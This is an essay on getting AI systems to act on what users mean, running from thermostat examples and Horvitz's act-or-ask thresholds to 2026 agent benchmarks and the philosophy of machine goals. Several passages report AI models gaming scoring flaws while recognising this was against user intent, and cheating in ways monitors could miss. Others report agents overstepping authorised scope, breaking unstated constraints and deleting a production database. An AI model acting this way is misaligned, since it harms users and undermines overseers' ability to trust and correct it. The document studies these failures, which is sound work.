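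A robot that uses inverse reward design considers why the designer wrote the reward function she did. This is inverse planning applied to the designer, with the written reward function as her action and the true reward function as what she wants. Under the noisy-rational model, she is more likely to write a reward function if it produces behaviour she would like in the places she is thinking about. There was no lava in those places, so she would have been equally likely to write the same function whether she hated lava or didn't mind it. What she wrote therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was before. If the robot also plans cautiously, giving weight to what could go badly under the reward functions that remain plausible, it drives around the lava.

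Suppose an engineer writes a thermostat's reward function while testing it in flats where the pipes never freeze. The function counts the cost of gas and the comfort of whoever is at home. A family then installs the thermostat in an old house and goes away for a cold weekend. Turning the heating off scores 6 points more than keeping the house just above freezing, so it is clearly the best choice under the written reward function.

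Suppose the thermostat assigns a 10% probability that the engineer cares about burst pipes, in which case a burst would lose 1,000 points. If there is a one in ten chance of a burst that weekend, turning the heating off risks an average loss of 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10 points to save 6. The thermostat should therefore leave the heating on low. The engineer never mentioned pipes, but this is only weak evidence that she doesn't care about them, because pipes never caused trouble in her tests.

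This only works if the thermostat can represent pipes, or at least detect that the house differs from the test flats in a way that might matter. It can also make a machine too cautious. An assistant that treats every unfamiliar folder as possibly important will never free any space on the mother's laptop. Eventually it has to ask her, and how often it should ask depends on how bad a mistake would be.

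### Would a machine that understood us obey us?

All these proposals assume that someone has to make the machine care about what its users mean. Some people think a sufficiently intelligent machine would care anyway. They argue that a very capable system will understand what people mean, and that a system that understands this will act on it.

Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) defends a version of the second premise. In the scenario of the title, people tell a machine to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on a drip of the brain chemical dopamine. Loosemore finds this incoherent. He argues that a machine clever enough to do this would know that its reasoning can be wrong, because its concepts may not fit the world exactly, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its calculations short. When its programmers protest that they didn't mean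 the drip, it therefore has strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong. To carry on regardless, it would have to treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they aren't.

He also objects to picturing the machine's motives as a single written goal. In the design he prefers, behaviour results from a great many weak constraints that influence one another, so one badly worded goal can't override everything else. He points out that people, then numbering about seven billion, were already systems of this kind. He expects a badly designed machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself along these lines. In the version he posted online, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he says only that the result would "(probably)" be safer.

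The usual answer is that knowing what somebody wants is different from wanting it too. Suppose the thermostat whose reward function counts only the gas bill could understand speech perfectly. On the night of the baby's fever, a parent says, "Keep it warm tonight." The thermostat correctly predicts that the parents will be upset if the house gets cold. It turns the heating down anyway, because that saves gas and its reward function has no penalty for upsetting them. It has made no factual error, so learning that it is fallible gives it no reason to act differently. The parents' protest shows that the engineer wrote the wrong reward function, but the thermostat still chooses by that function.

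Loosemore could reply that the engineer should add a part that checks plans with the family first. He discusses an objection to this from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI. A machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains if that were easier than improving the code. Loosemore asks why a machine required to check before acting would rewire anyone before it had checked. His reply is fair if checking is a firm rule that comes before any action, but much weaker if approval is just another quantity for the machine to maximise.

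Critics of the argument also pointed out that programmers have to build the first version of a system before it understands very much, so they can't use the finished system's understanding to write its original goals. Language models have made this less of a problem. They learn a great deal about what people mean from their training text, and developers then train them further to follow instructions, so nobody has to define "old files" in code. But developers still have to get a model to act on what it has learned, so the first premise doesn't guarantee the second.

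Ordinary experience with these models fits this. According to Herd, they rarely fail to follow instructions, and developers probably wouldn't release one that failed often. That is good evidence that machines can do what people mean fairly reliably, but not that understanding makes them do it. A model trained only to continue text may respond to a request by writing more requests, even if it has learned enough to answer. Its developers get useful answers from it by training it to give them.

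More direct evidence comes from cases where a model recognises what the user wants and does something else. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers sometimes exploited flaws in its scoring instead of doing the task properly. METR asked one of them, OpenAI's o3, whether what it had planned or done matched the user's intention. It answered no on many tasks, and in one case it did so ten times out of ten.

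Telling the model to solve the task as intended did not stop it from cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that Yudkowsky founded, reports that the model cheated in 80% of METR's trials with the original wording and 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended. METR tried each wording only 20 times, so the increase may be chance.

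The finding has limits. On some tasks o3 reliably said that its actions fit the user's intention, so it may have misunderstood those tasks. METR also suggests that models might treat its tests as a kind of game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. And a model that gives the right answer when asked may not have used that knowledge when it chose what to do. This last possibility would still count against the second premise, because understanding isn't enough if a system can have the relevant knowledge without applying it.

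METR's explanation is that developers had also trained these models to get high scores on problems that software can mark automatically. Its tests probably resembled that training more than they resembled the training in following instructions. Training makes exploiting a flaw more likely if doing so earns a high score. MIRI describes a less serious case of the same effect, in which a system that scored OpenAI's models gave higher marks to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models learned to mention them, OpenAI used some of those answers to train new models, and several models ended up mentioning such creatures excessively without being asked.

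This evidence supports Loosemore's proposal for a separate check more than his claim that understanding leads to obedience. If a model can often recognise that its plan isn't what the user wants, developers can ask it about the plan before it acts, and stop the plan if it says the user wouldn't want it. This check would miss the tasks on which o3 wrongly approved of its own behaviour. METR also warns against punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. It suggests that developers use what the monitor finds to fix the scoring instead.

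## When should a system act on its guess, and when should it ask?

Suppose the assistant on the mother's laptop thinks she probably wants to get rid of an old downloads folder, but isn't sure. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, shows how to work out whether "probably" is good enough. The assistant needs the probability p that she wants the folder gone, and a value between 0 and 1 for each of the four ways things could turn out. These values are invented:

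| | She wants the folder gone | She wants to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant removes it | 1 | 0.9 if she can get it back, 0.1 if she can't |
| The assistant leaves it alone | 0.4 | 1 |

If she wants the folder gone, removing it is better than leaving it by B = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If she wants to keep it, removing it is worse by L, which is 0.1 or 0.9 depending on whether she can get it back. On average, acting beats doing nothing by

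$$pB - (1-p)L$$

This is positive whenever p is above the threshold

$$p^* = \frac{L}{L+B}$$

If the assistant moves the folder to a backup drive, she can easily copy it back, so L = 0.1 and the threshold is 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. If it erases the folder, L = 0.9 and the threshold is 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. A one-in-six chance that she wants the folder gone is enough to justify moving it, but not erasing it.

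The formula gives a sensible threshold only if the values put into it are sensible. Here the threshold is only 0.6, even though nobody can undo the action, because the values make the loss just one and a half times the gain. If the folder held the only copies of the family's photos, losing them might be a hundred times worse than being short of disk space, and the threshold would be 100/101, or about 0.99.

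Those values change with circumstances. Horvitz points out that unwanted help is worse when the user is absorbed in something else, which raises the threshold. A larger screen lowers it, because an unwanted window covers less of what the user is looking at. Being in a hurry also lowers it if going without help is then worse.

### What a question costs

The assistant can also ask. Suppose a question costs the mother c in time and irritation, and she always answers correctly. Compared with doing nothing, asking then gains B − c if she wants the folder gone and loses c if she doesn't, which averages pB − c. Asking beats doing nothing when p is above c/B, and acting beats asking when p is above 1 − c/L. (Horvitz's version is more general, and gives asking separate values for the two cases.)

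With c = 0.05, the assistant should ask about erasing the folder when p is between 0.08 and 0.94, but about moving it to the backup drive only when p is between 0.08 and 0.5. Being able to ask therefore makes a large difference for erasing, which is irreversible and was acceptable at p = 0.6 when the only alternative was to do nothing. If c is 0.1 instead, the assistant should never ask about moving the folder, because the question would be as annoying as the mistake.

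Maes and Kozierok's email agent already had two thresholds like these, which users set themselves. By the formula, a user who lets the agent act without asking once its confidence reaches 0.9 is treating a mistake as ten times as bad as a question.

People don't always read the question, though. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that users of its programming assistant, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval. But suppose the mother says yes to half of all requests without reading them. The assistant should then ask about erasing the folder only if p is between about 0.48 and 0.89. Below 0.48, the risk that she will approve an unwanted erasure without reading the request is too high, so the assistant shouldn't ask.

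Horvitz built his thresholds into Lookout, a program that read the email a user had just opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the probability, it filled in an appointment, asked the user, or did nothing. If the user ignored its question, it displayed an apology and disappeared. Users could set the thresholds or the values used to calculate them.

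Lookout could also do only part of the job. If it couldn't find a day and time in the message, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the user to fill in the rest. This is often better than guessing or asking, because the user has nothing to undo and no question to answer.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Horvitz had worked on a similar problem in Lumière, a project that Microsoft Research started in 1993 to infer what help people needed with software from what they did. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (2013) began by testing whether human experts could do this, as they describe in *The Lumière Project*, a paper first presented in 1998. They gave users tasks in Excel and told them that an experimental help system would occasionally offer advice. The advice actually came from experts in another room, who could see the user's screen but did not know the tasks.

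The experts could often work out what a user was trying to do, but they were usually unsure, and their mistakes were harmful. Users took even bad advice seriously and tried the features it mentioned. When the experts saw this, they concluded that they had guessed correctly and gave more of the same advice, though their own advice had partly created the evidence they were relying on. With practice, they became more cautious and began their advice with phrases like "if you are trying to".

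The researchers also noted which clues the experts relied on, such as searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity, or undoing something immediately. They put these into a *Bayesian network*, a model of how some things make others more or less likely. Suppose the father is making a spreadsheet of the heating bills, and there is a 10% chance that he needs help with charts. He searches through the menus, which is six times as likely if he needs help as if he doesn't, so the probability rises to 40%. Then he pauses, which is two and a half times as likely if he needs help, so it rises to about 63%. (The numbers are invented, and the two clues are assumed to be otherwise unrelated.) But people also pause for other reasons, such as a crying baby, so the network included distraction as another possible cause.

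Older actions counted for less because users move on to new goals. The Excel prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem and could combine the user's actions with the words of a typed question. It offered unrequested help only when the probability that the user wanted help exceeded a threshold, which the user could change with a slider. The offer appeared in a small window that did not interrupt typing and disappeared if ignored.

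In January 1997 Microsoft released the Office Assistant, which used parts of this research. It covered thousands of possible goals in each program, but it considered only a few simple, recent actions and kept no record of how experienced the user was. It also analysed typed questions without considering the user's actions. Most importantly, Microsoft replaced the part that decided when to offer help with a simpler set of rules for when the animated character should appear with a tip. The Bayesian model worked only when a user asked for help. Horvitz writes in *Lumiere Project* that this plan worried the researchers because they expected the tips to be distracting.

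Many users came to dislike the Office Assistant, especially its paperclip character, Clippy, partly because it gave unwanted tips. The system behind those tips had not weighed how disruptive an interruption would be, so Clippy's failure is poor evidence against Horvitz's method. It is no evidence for the method either, because Microsoft never gave Office users the full version. People also found the character itself irritating, so a better rule for interrupting might not have saved it. The account of what went wrong comes from the researchers whose advice Microsoft didn't take. Their own study also suggests that the problem was more basic than timing, since even human experts watching the screen often guessed wrong.

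### Should a machine ever overrule an order?

When a user gives an order that conflicts with the machine's estimate of what she wants, the machine has to decide which to follow. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows a person's latest order with one that treats orders as evidence of the person's preferences and acts on its estimate of them. The paper shows that the second robot can do better if people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences.

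Suppose the mother sets the night temperature from her phone, and one evening she types 27 °C instead of 17 °C. A thermostat that always follows her setting heats the house to 27 °C. One that has records of her choosing 17 °C for months infers that 27 °C is probably a mistake and keeps the house cool, as she wanted.

This advantage depends on having a good model of the person. A thermostat that can't represent guests, like the one that learned from the visiting daughter, might overrule the mother when she sets 24 °C for a grandmother who feels the cold. Her order contains the information that its model lacks, so a thermostat that overrules surprising orders will reject the evidence that would correct its model. Milli and colleagues find that leaving something the person cares about out of the model does more harm than including things she doesn't care about. A machine that considers more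 possibilities is less certain about what she wants, so it obeys more often.

They suggest that robots should decide when to obey, but err on the side of obedience. That seems right, especially for a thermostat that can message a phone. It can ask the mother whether she meant 27 °C, so it rarely needs to overrule anyone.

### Do present agents ask?

Today's assistants are often *agents*, programs in which a language model carries out a long task by running one command after another. The *harness* is the software that runs the commands and returns the results to the model. In 2026, several groups tested what agents do when their instructions leave something out.

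In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from three existing tests and deleted one or two details from each. They ran agents on the altered tasks several times to see how much the missing details mattered, and kept 285 of them. Agents then tried these with and without a tool for asking a simulated user, who knew the deleted details but answered only questions about them. The table compares three models on two of the tests, one about using software tools and the other about repairing code. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

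| Model | Tool use: asked in | Tool use: success without and with asking | Code repair: asked in | Code repair: success without and with asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% of trials | 42%, 74% | 81% of trials | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

With complete instructions, these models had solved between 87% and 100% of the original tasks, so removing details hurt their performance substantially, and asking recovered much of the loss. Sonnet asked far less often when repairing code, perhaps because an agent can look for clues in the code. But GPT-5.2 gained 22 percentage points on those tasks by asking, so the code evidently didn't contain everything. According to a language model acting as judge, GPT-5.2 also asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked something.

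Agents do respond to the cost of a question, at least when someone tells them about it. In 300 trials with Sonnet on the tool-use tasks, Pu and colleagues added a note about the user to the instructions:

- When the note described a busy executive, Sonnet asked 124 questions, which improved its average progress by 16.7 points.
- With no note, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points.
- When the user was supposedly sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points.

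Going from 124 to 186 questions added 6.6 points, and the next 80 questions added only 2.3. When the penalty for asking was high, Sonnet mostly dropped the less useful questions, as it should.

Horvitz's formula also implies that an agent should be more reluctant to act the more damage a mistake would do. Ji and colleagues tested this on 69 tasks in *DevOps*, the work of building, releasing and running software. They wrote each task in 32 ways, varying how clearly the request stated the action, how clearly it identified the thing to act on, and whether the action would affect a contained system or a shared one where mistakes spread. The right action was the same in every version of a task. An automatic check recorded whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or gone further than necessary.

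Agents acted almost as often when they could do more damage, in 64.0% of runs on shared systems compared with 65.5% on contained ones. Some of those actions were reasonable, since an agent should change a live system when an engineer clearly asks it to. But only two of the 32 versions of each task fully specified both the action and its target, so in most runs the agent had good reason to hesitate.

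Whether the request identified its target mattered most. When the request named the target exactly, the agent changed the right thing and nothing else in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. That share fell to 8.6% when the request used a phrase that fitted several things, such as "the old one". Overall, the agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the model and harness, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted.

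Models differed in how often they asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of runs in Anthropic's harness, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. Because DeepSeek-v4 acted so often, it had the most fully correct runs (36.8%) and also the most oversteps (46.3%). A company that chose an agent by counting completed tasks would therefore pick the one that overstepped most often. The rate of asking also depended on the harness. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's harness but only 10.5% in another, possibly because OpenAI's gave it an explicit way to ask.

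These rates don't predict how often accidents happen at work, because the researchers had switched off the step in which a person approves each command, and two of the three models were small, cheap ones. But Ji and colleagues describe a reported accident at PocketOS in 2026, in which an agent that was supposed to be working on a test system deleted the company's production database and its backups.

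### Gaps that agents don't notice

An agent can ask only about gaps it notices. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, separated three kinds of missing information: the goal, the context needed to reach it (such as which data to use), and the constraints on how to do so. They made seven versions of 48 tasks, one complete and six with something missing or ambiguous. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, tried every version three times in each of four harnesses, which makes 20,160 runs. These are some of the averages:

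| What the agent was told | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Everything but the goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Everything but key context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Everything, but with ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Everything but the constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Without a clear goal, agents usually failed to finish, which a user would notice. Without the constraints, they finished as often as they did with full instructions, but nearly always did something those instructions would have forbidden. The zero in the last row is a harsh measure, because the agents had no way to know the rules they were breaking. The row above it is fairer, because those agents had been told that restrictions existed and could have asked how far these went. They still broke them in more than half of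 the runs.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the same agent's average on the complete version of the task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that one question would bring out everything the agent needed to know. Even so, it shows that agents ask when they are stuck, and that missing constraints don't stop them from continuing.

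The same thing happens when people ask for information instead of action. *Deep-research agents* search the web and write long reports with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first looked at how three junior researchers reworded their questions after a disappointing answer. The first attempts often left out the scope of the question, the precise technical term, or the kind of answer they wanted. Wen and colleagues then removed such details from questions in three existing tests.

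On one of these tests, with all such details removed, the agents' scores for covering the original question fell by 60% to 65%. Their citations were about as accurate as before, so a reader who checked the sources would have found little wrong. One question was about using the drug tranexamic acid to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the tonsillectomy wasn't mentioned, the report dealt largely with people coughing up blood, and its score dropped from 0.83 to 0.42.

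The agents rarely pointed out that anything was missing. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 18.1% of these runs, stated an assumption in 7.6%, and otherwise answered as if the question were complete. The other two agents almost never asked. But it is hard to blame an agent for missing some of these gaps. A question about using a drug to control bleeding makes sense even if it doesn't mention the tonsils, and a human librarian might not have asked either. Stating an assumption would be an easy precaution, since a reader who sees "I have assumed you mean bleeding from the lungs" can correct it at once. In Wen and colleagues' data, answers with a stated assumption mostly lost more quality than answers without one, probably because agents stated assumptions when the question was especially unclear.

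### Rewarding questions that tell the agent something

Training is one way to get better questions, but it needs a measure of how good a question is. One candidate is information gain, the measure by which the thermostat learns more from a free night than from an ordinary one. Suppose the assistant thinks the mother is equally likely to mean any of four folders. The answer to "Shall I go ahead?" gives no information about which one she means. The answer to "Do you mean the downloads?" gives about 0.8 bits on average, and the answer to "Which of these four?" gives 2 bits, which is enough to identify the folder.

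Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used this idea to train a small language model, the *clarifier*, that works alongside an agent. After the agent uses a tool, the clarifier looks at the conversation and the result and decides whether to put a question to the user. In training, a simulated user answers, and the clarifier's reward is

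$$\text{reward} = \overline{\log P}(\text{true goal} \mid \text{conversation, question, answer}) - \overline{\log P}(\text{true goal} \mid \text{conversation})$$

P is the probability that the model assigns to a written description of what the user really wants, and the bar means an average over the words (strictly, word pieces) of that description. If the answer raises the typical probability of each word from 0.30 to 0.36, the reward is log(0.36/0.30), or about 0.18. A pointless question can distract the model and lower the probability, making the reward negative. The reward for not asking is zero, so the clarifier learns to ask only when the answer is likely to be useful.

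Deng and colleagues made the simulated user reveal details only in response to specific, relevant questions. If it had revealed its goal in response to any vague question, the clarifier would have earned high rewards without learning to ask good ones.

Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on 500 examples of customer service for a shop, then tested it on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Averaged over five agents, success rose from 23.6% with no clarifier to 27.3% with it. The clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task and made the whole interaction only 0.3 steps longer. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and success was slightly lower than with no clarifier, at 23.0%. In a separate comparison with one agent, rewarding questions that another language model judged to be good lowered success on the airline tasks to 8.0%, compared with 14.3% for asking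 nothing and 17.3% for the information-gain reward.

The improvement is modest, and with 50 airline tasks, two percentage points is a single task. The agents were part of the problem, since one succeeded in only 18% of tasks even with the user's full instructions, so no clarifier could have helped it much. The method also requires the user's true goal during training, which is available only for invented users.

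More basically, the reward leaves out both L and c from Horvitz's calculation. A question about the colour of a shirt can be as informative as one about which account to close, although closing the wrong account would be much worse than picking the wrong colour. And since any gain in information earns a positive reward, the reward doesn't directly discourage the clarifier from interrupting a busy user. A better reward would measure how much the answer improves the agent's decision, then subtract a penalty for asking.

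### What the developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents on how their models should behave, and both tell the model to look past the literal words of a request. The December 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* asks models to consider the intent behind an instruction. When they are unsure, they should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking the user for more information, which is Horvitz's comparison without the numbers.

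Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, but someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want the argument changed. The constitution also distinguishes the request from the goal behind it, in a way that is close to "do what I mean and check". If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should mention them, since the user presumably wants the program to work, but it shouldn't necessarily fix them.

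The companies differ more on what a model may do when it works on its own. OpenAI wants the model and the user to agree on a scope, with a time limit, that sets what the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it should stop and check. The model should stay within that scope even if going further looks helpful, and should ask before doing anything risky that the agreement doesn't clearly cover. Anthropic also tells Claude to stay within what people have authorised, but relies more on Claude's judgement. Claude should avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have forbidden, or would forbid if asked. Since waiting for a reply can hold up a long task, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that are easy to reverse. It should be most willing to pause just before a destructive step.

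An agreed scope is easier to check, but people rarely spell one out. The mother who says "clear out my old files" hasn't listed acceptable side effects, so the assistant still has to infer most of the agreement. Anthropic's test covers what she didn't mention, but it requires Claude to predict her objections, and Huang and colleagues found that agents are bad at respecting limits that nobody has clearly stated. Both companies call for extra care with destructive actions, but the agents in Ji and colleagues' tests mostly failed to distinguish those actions from others.

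Writing a rule down doesn't ensure that a model follows it. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in the company's tests, although OpenAI had been telling its models to do so since at least December 2025.

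## What would it take for a machine to have a goal of its own?

When an AI model goes beyond what its users authorised, people naturally say that it was pursuing something of its own. But a badly made tool can also do more than its owner asked, so the model may not have had a goal at all. In the weak sense used so far, even a plain thermostat has a goal. Philosophers have proposed stricter requirements. Four systems that could all run the same family's heating show how much these differ:

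- A plain thermostat switches the boiler on and off to keep the room at 17 °C.
- A scheduling thermostat has learned from the family's adjustments to turn the heating down at 22:00.
- A reward-trained controller tries different ways of running the boiler, earns points for a cool bedroom and a low bill, and comes to do whatever earns the most.
- An assistant built on a language model can operate the heating, and the mother has asked it to keep the bedroom cool tonight.

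### Steering by the error

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, gave one of the least demanding accounts. They looked only at what goes into an object and what comes out, so that they could describe animals and machines in the same terms. They called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition. A clock was built for a purpose but doesn't meet it, because its hands aren't moving toward any final condition.

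The torpedo works by *negative feedback*, meaning the size of its error controls how it corrects its course. The plain thermostat does too, because the gap between 17 °C and the sensor's reading controls the boiler. The scheduling thermostat adds a timetable that changes the target temperature. It steers towards each target, but not towards the family's comfort, which it doesn't measure. The reward-trained controller steers during use if it reads the temperature. Its score also corrected its behaviour during training. The assistant steers if it keeps checking the bedroom. If it sends one command and stops, it is more like a snake striking at a frog, Rosenblueth and colleagues' example of behaviour too fast for feedback to correct.

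Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked nearly every part of this definition. His best-known objection is that people can seek things that don't exist. Suppose the father searches the cellar for a spare fuse that nobody ever bought. His search has a purpose, but there is no fuse that he could reach or that could send back signals about how far away he is.

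Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They asked readers to imagine a car chasing a man to run him down, and what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a person or a set of sensors was steering. It may make no difference to predicting the chase. But a human driver could be chasing a stranger he has mistaken for his enemy. An observer judging only by his behavior would conclude that his goal is to hit the stranger, when he is trying to hit his enemy.

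A defender of the feedback account could say that the father compares what he finds with an idea of a fuse, just as a thermostat with a broken boiler compares the room's temperature with its setting. That answers Taylor, but it puts the goal inside the system, where Rosenblueth and colleagues had chosen not to look.

The account also includes systems that don't have goals. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* discusses two traditional signs of a goal: a system can reach the same state from different starting points, and it returns there when something disturbs it. A marble in a bowl shows both. One attempt to exclude such cases requires at least two independent forces that restore the system to its state. Bedau answers that a steel pendulum hanging over a magnet has two such forces, and nobody thinks the magnet gives the pendulum a goal.

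Whether a system has a goal doesn't seem to depend on whether people care about the state it reaches. Animals that nobody has discovered presumably have goals, and caring where a marble ends up doesn't give the marble one. Faulty systems are another problem for the feedback account. If a thermostat's dial sticks at 25 °C, the account implies that its goal is now 25 °C, but we would rather say that it is failing to do its job. Bedau concludes that the account fails because it leaves out value.

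### Describing a thermostat as a believer

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was less worried about including too much. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argues that ascribing beliefs and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, and sometimes necessary to express what we know about it. In his example, a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and its goal is for the room to be all right. He considers such a description legitimate if it conveys the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us predict, understand or repair the machine. For a plain thermostat, the description is legitimate but hardly useful, because anyone can understand the switch without it.

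The philosopher John Searle made fun of this claim. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reproduces a passage in which he calls it his favourite exaggerated claim about computers and says he admires McCarthy's courage. McCarthy enjoyed the provocation but also had a serious plan. His *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (1983) describe elaborating the thermostat until it becomes hard to say what we know about it without mental terms.

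The scheduling thermostats of the 2010s were already some way along this path. "It thinks nobody is home" briefly and accurately explains why the one mentioned earlier let its owner's room overheat while he was working at home. From that explanation, he can correctly conclude that he should walk past the motion sensor.

Daniel Dennett developed a similar idea into a general account. To take the *intentional stance* towards a system is to predict it by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". If any successful prediction were enough, this would include thermometers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, explain that Dennett can exclude them by requiring that we explain the system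 better by attributing beliefs and desires to it than by treating it as a physical object or as a device built to do a job.

By this test, the plain thermostat barely qualifies, if at all. The scheduling thermostat is also easier to predict from its design. It made a habit of the visiting daughter's preferences, which would have surprised someone who expected it to serve the family's comfort but not someone who knew that it repeats recurring adjustments. The reward-trained controller is a better candidate, since it may have found ways of running the boiler that its engineers never thought of but could have predicted from its rewards. The assistant is better still. If it tries the mother's heating app, which fails, and then messages the father to turn the dial, the goal of a cool bedroom explains both actions, while the details of the software would be very hard to use. Researchers can measure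 how much a goal improves prediction.

List reports the common objection that this view makes agency depend largely on the observer. If treating a controller as having a goal is merely convenient for people who can't follow its code, then it should have no goal for an engineer who can.

Dennett replies in *Real Patterns* (1991) that the patterns are real. A pattern exists in data if there is a shorter way to describe the data than listing every item, whether or not anyone has noticed it. An observer who could predict every particle in the house but had no concept of a goal would correctly predict that the mother would turn the dial on Monday, use her phone on Tuesday and shout down the stairs on Wednesday. But she would miss that these events have something in common, and that if the phone had been flat on Tuesday, some other action would have led to the same cool bedroom. Anyone who does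 notice this can make good predictions with far less work, and the pattern is still there even if a better engineer can predict without it.

This is a good answer to the charge that goals are a matter of convenience, but it leaves some questions without answers, as Dennett accepts. If "a room at 17 °C" and "the family's comfort" predict a device's behaviour equally well in every situation, on his view there is no further fact about which is its real goal.

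### Acting as if one's beliefs were true

Robert Stalnaker's 1984 account, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, defines desires and beliefs by how a system is disposed to act. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

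On this account, the father wants a fuse even though there isn't one, because his search would succeed if his belief about the cellar were true. The account also explains mistakes. If someone puts a lamp under the plain thermostat, the sensor warms up, the boiler stays off and the house gets cold. Keeping the boiler off would be the right response if the room were as warm as the sensor, so we can describe the thermostat as having a desire for 17 °C and a false belief about the room's temperature.

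But the account defines belief and desire in terms of each other. Suppose an electrician wires a thermostat backwards, so that it turns the boiler on when the room is too warm. The thermostat could desire an ever hotter house, or it could desire 17 °C and falsely believe that boilers cool rooms. Its dispositions are the same either way, just as the family that likes cool nights behaves like a family that hates them and always chooses the worst option. Something besides dispositions has to determine which desire it has, such as how the device is built or how it came to be that way.

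Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that on Stalnaker's account even a simple reward-trained agent could have beliefs, provided it responds to changes around it in ways that help it reach its goals. The plain thermostat arguably qualifies too. The scheduling thermostat desires whatever temperature its timetable sets, but it doesn't desire a cool night as such, because it would do nothing to cool the night if somebody erased the 22:00 entry.

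Their main example is closer to the assistant. In 2023 Park and colleagues built Smallville, a simulated town in which a language model made plans for each character from a file of that character's memories. One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. She then invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Very little besides the party connects all those conversations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini infer that, on any plausible account of this type, she wanted to plan the party, although somebody else had written that goal into her file.

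Some philosophers think desire also involves a disposition to have certain conscious experiences. On the *hedonic theory*, desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so if machines feel nothing, none of the four heating systems desires anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that we can imagine someone who acts purely out of duty and gets no pleasure from it, yet seems to want to do the right thing. They conclude that pleasure can't be essential to wanting.

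### A goal inside the machine

Two systems can have the same dispositions for very different reasons. Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) describes a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. It holds intelligent conversations by looking up each input in a gigantic database and returning the reply stored there. It could talk sensibly about keeping a bedroom cool without working anything out. Many philosophers therefore hold that a system has a goal only if the goal is represented inside it and guides what it does.

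Researchers who study animals often call behaviour goal-directed if, roughly, it results from a mental representation of the goal, according to *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022). Dickinson's definition for rats is stricter because it also requires a representation of the link between action and outcome.

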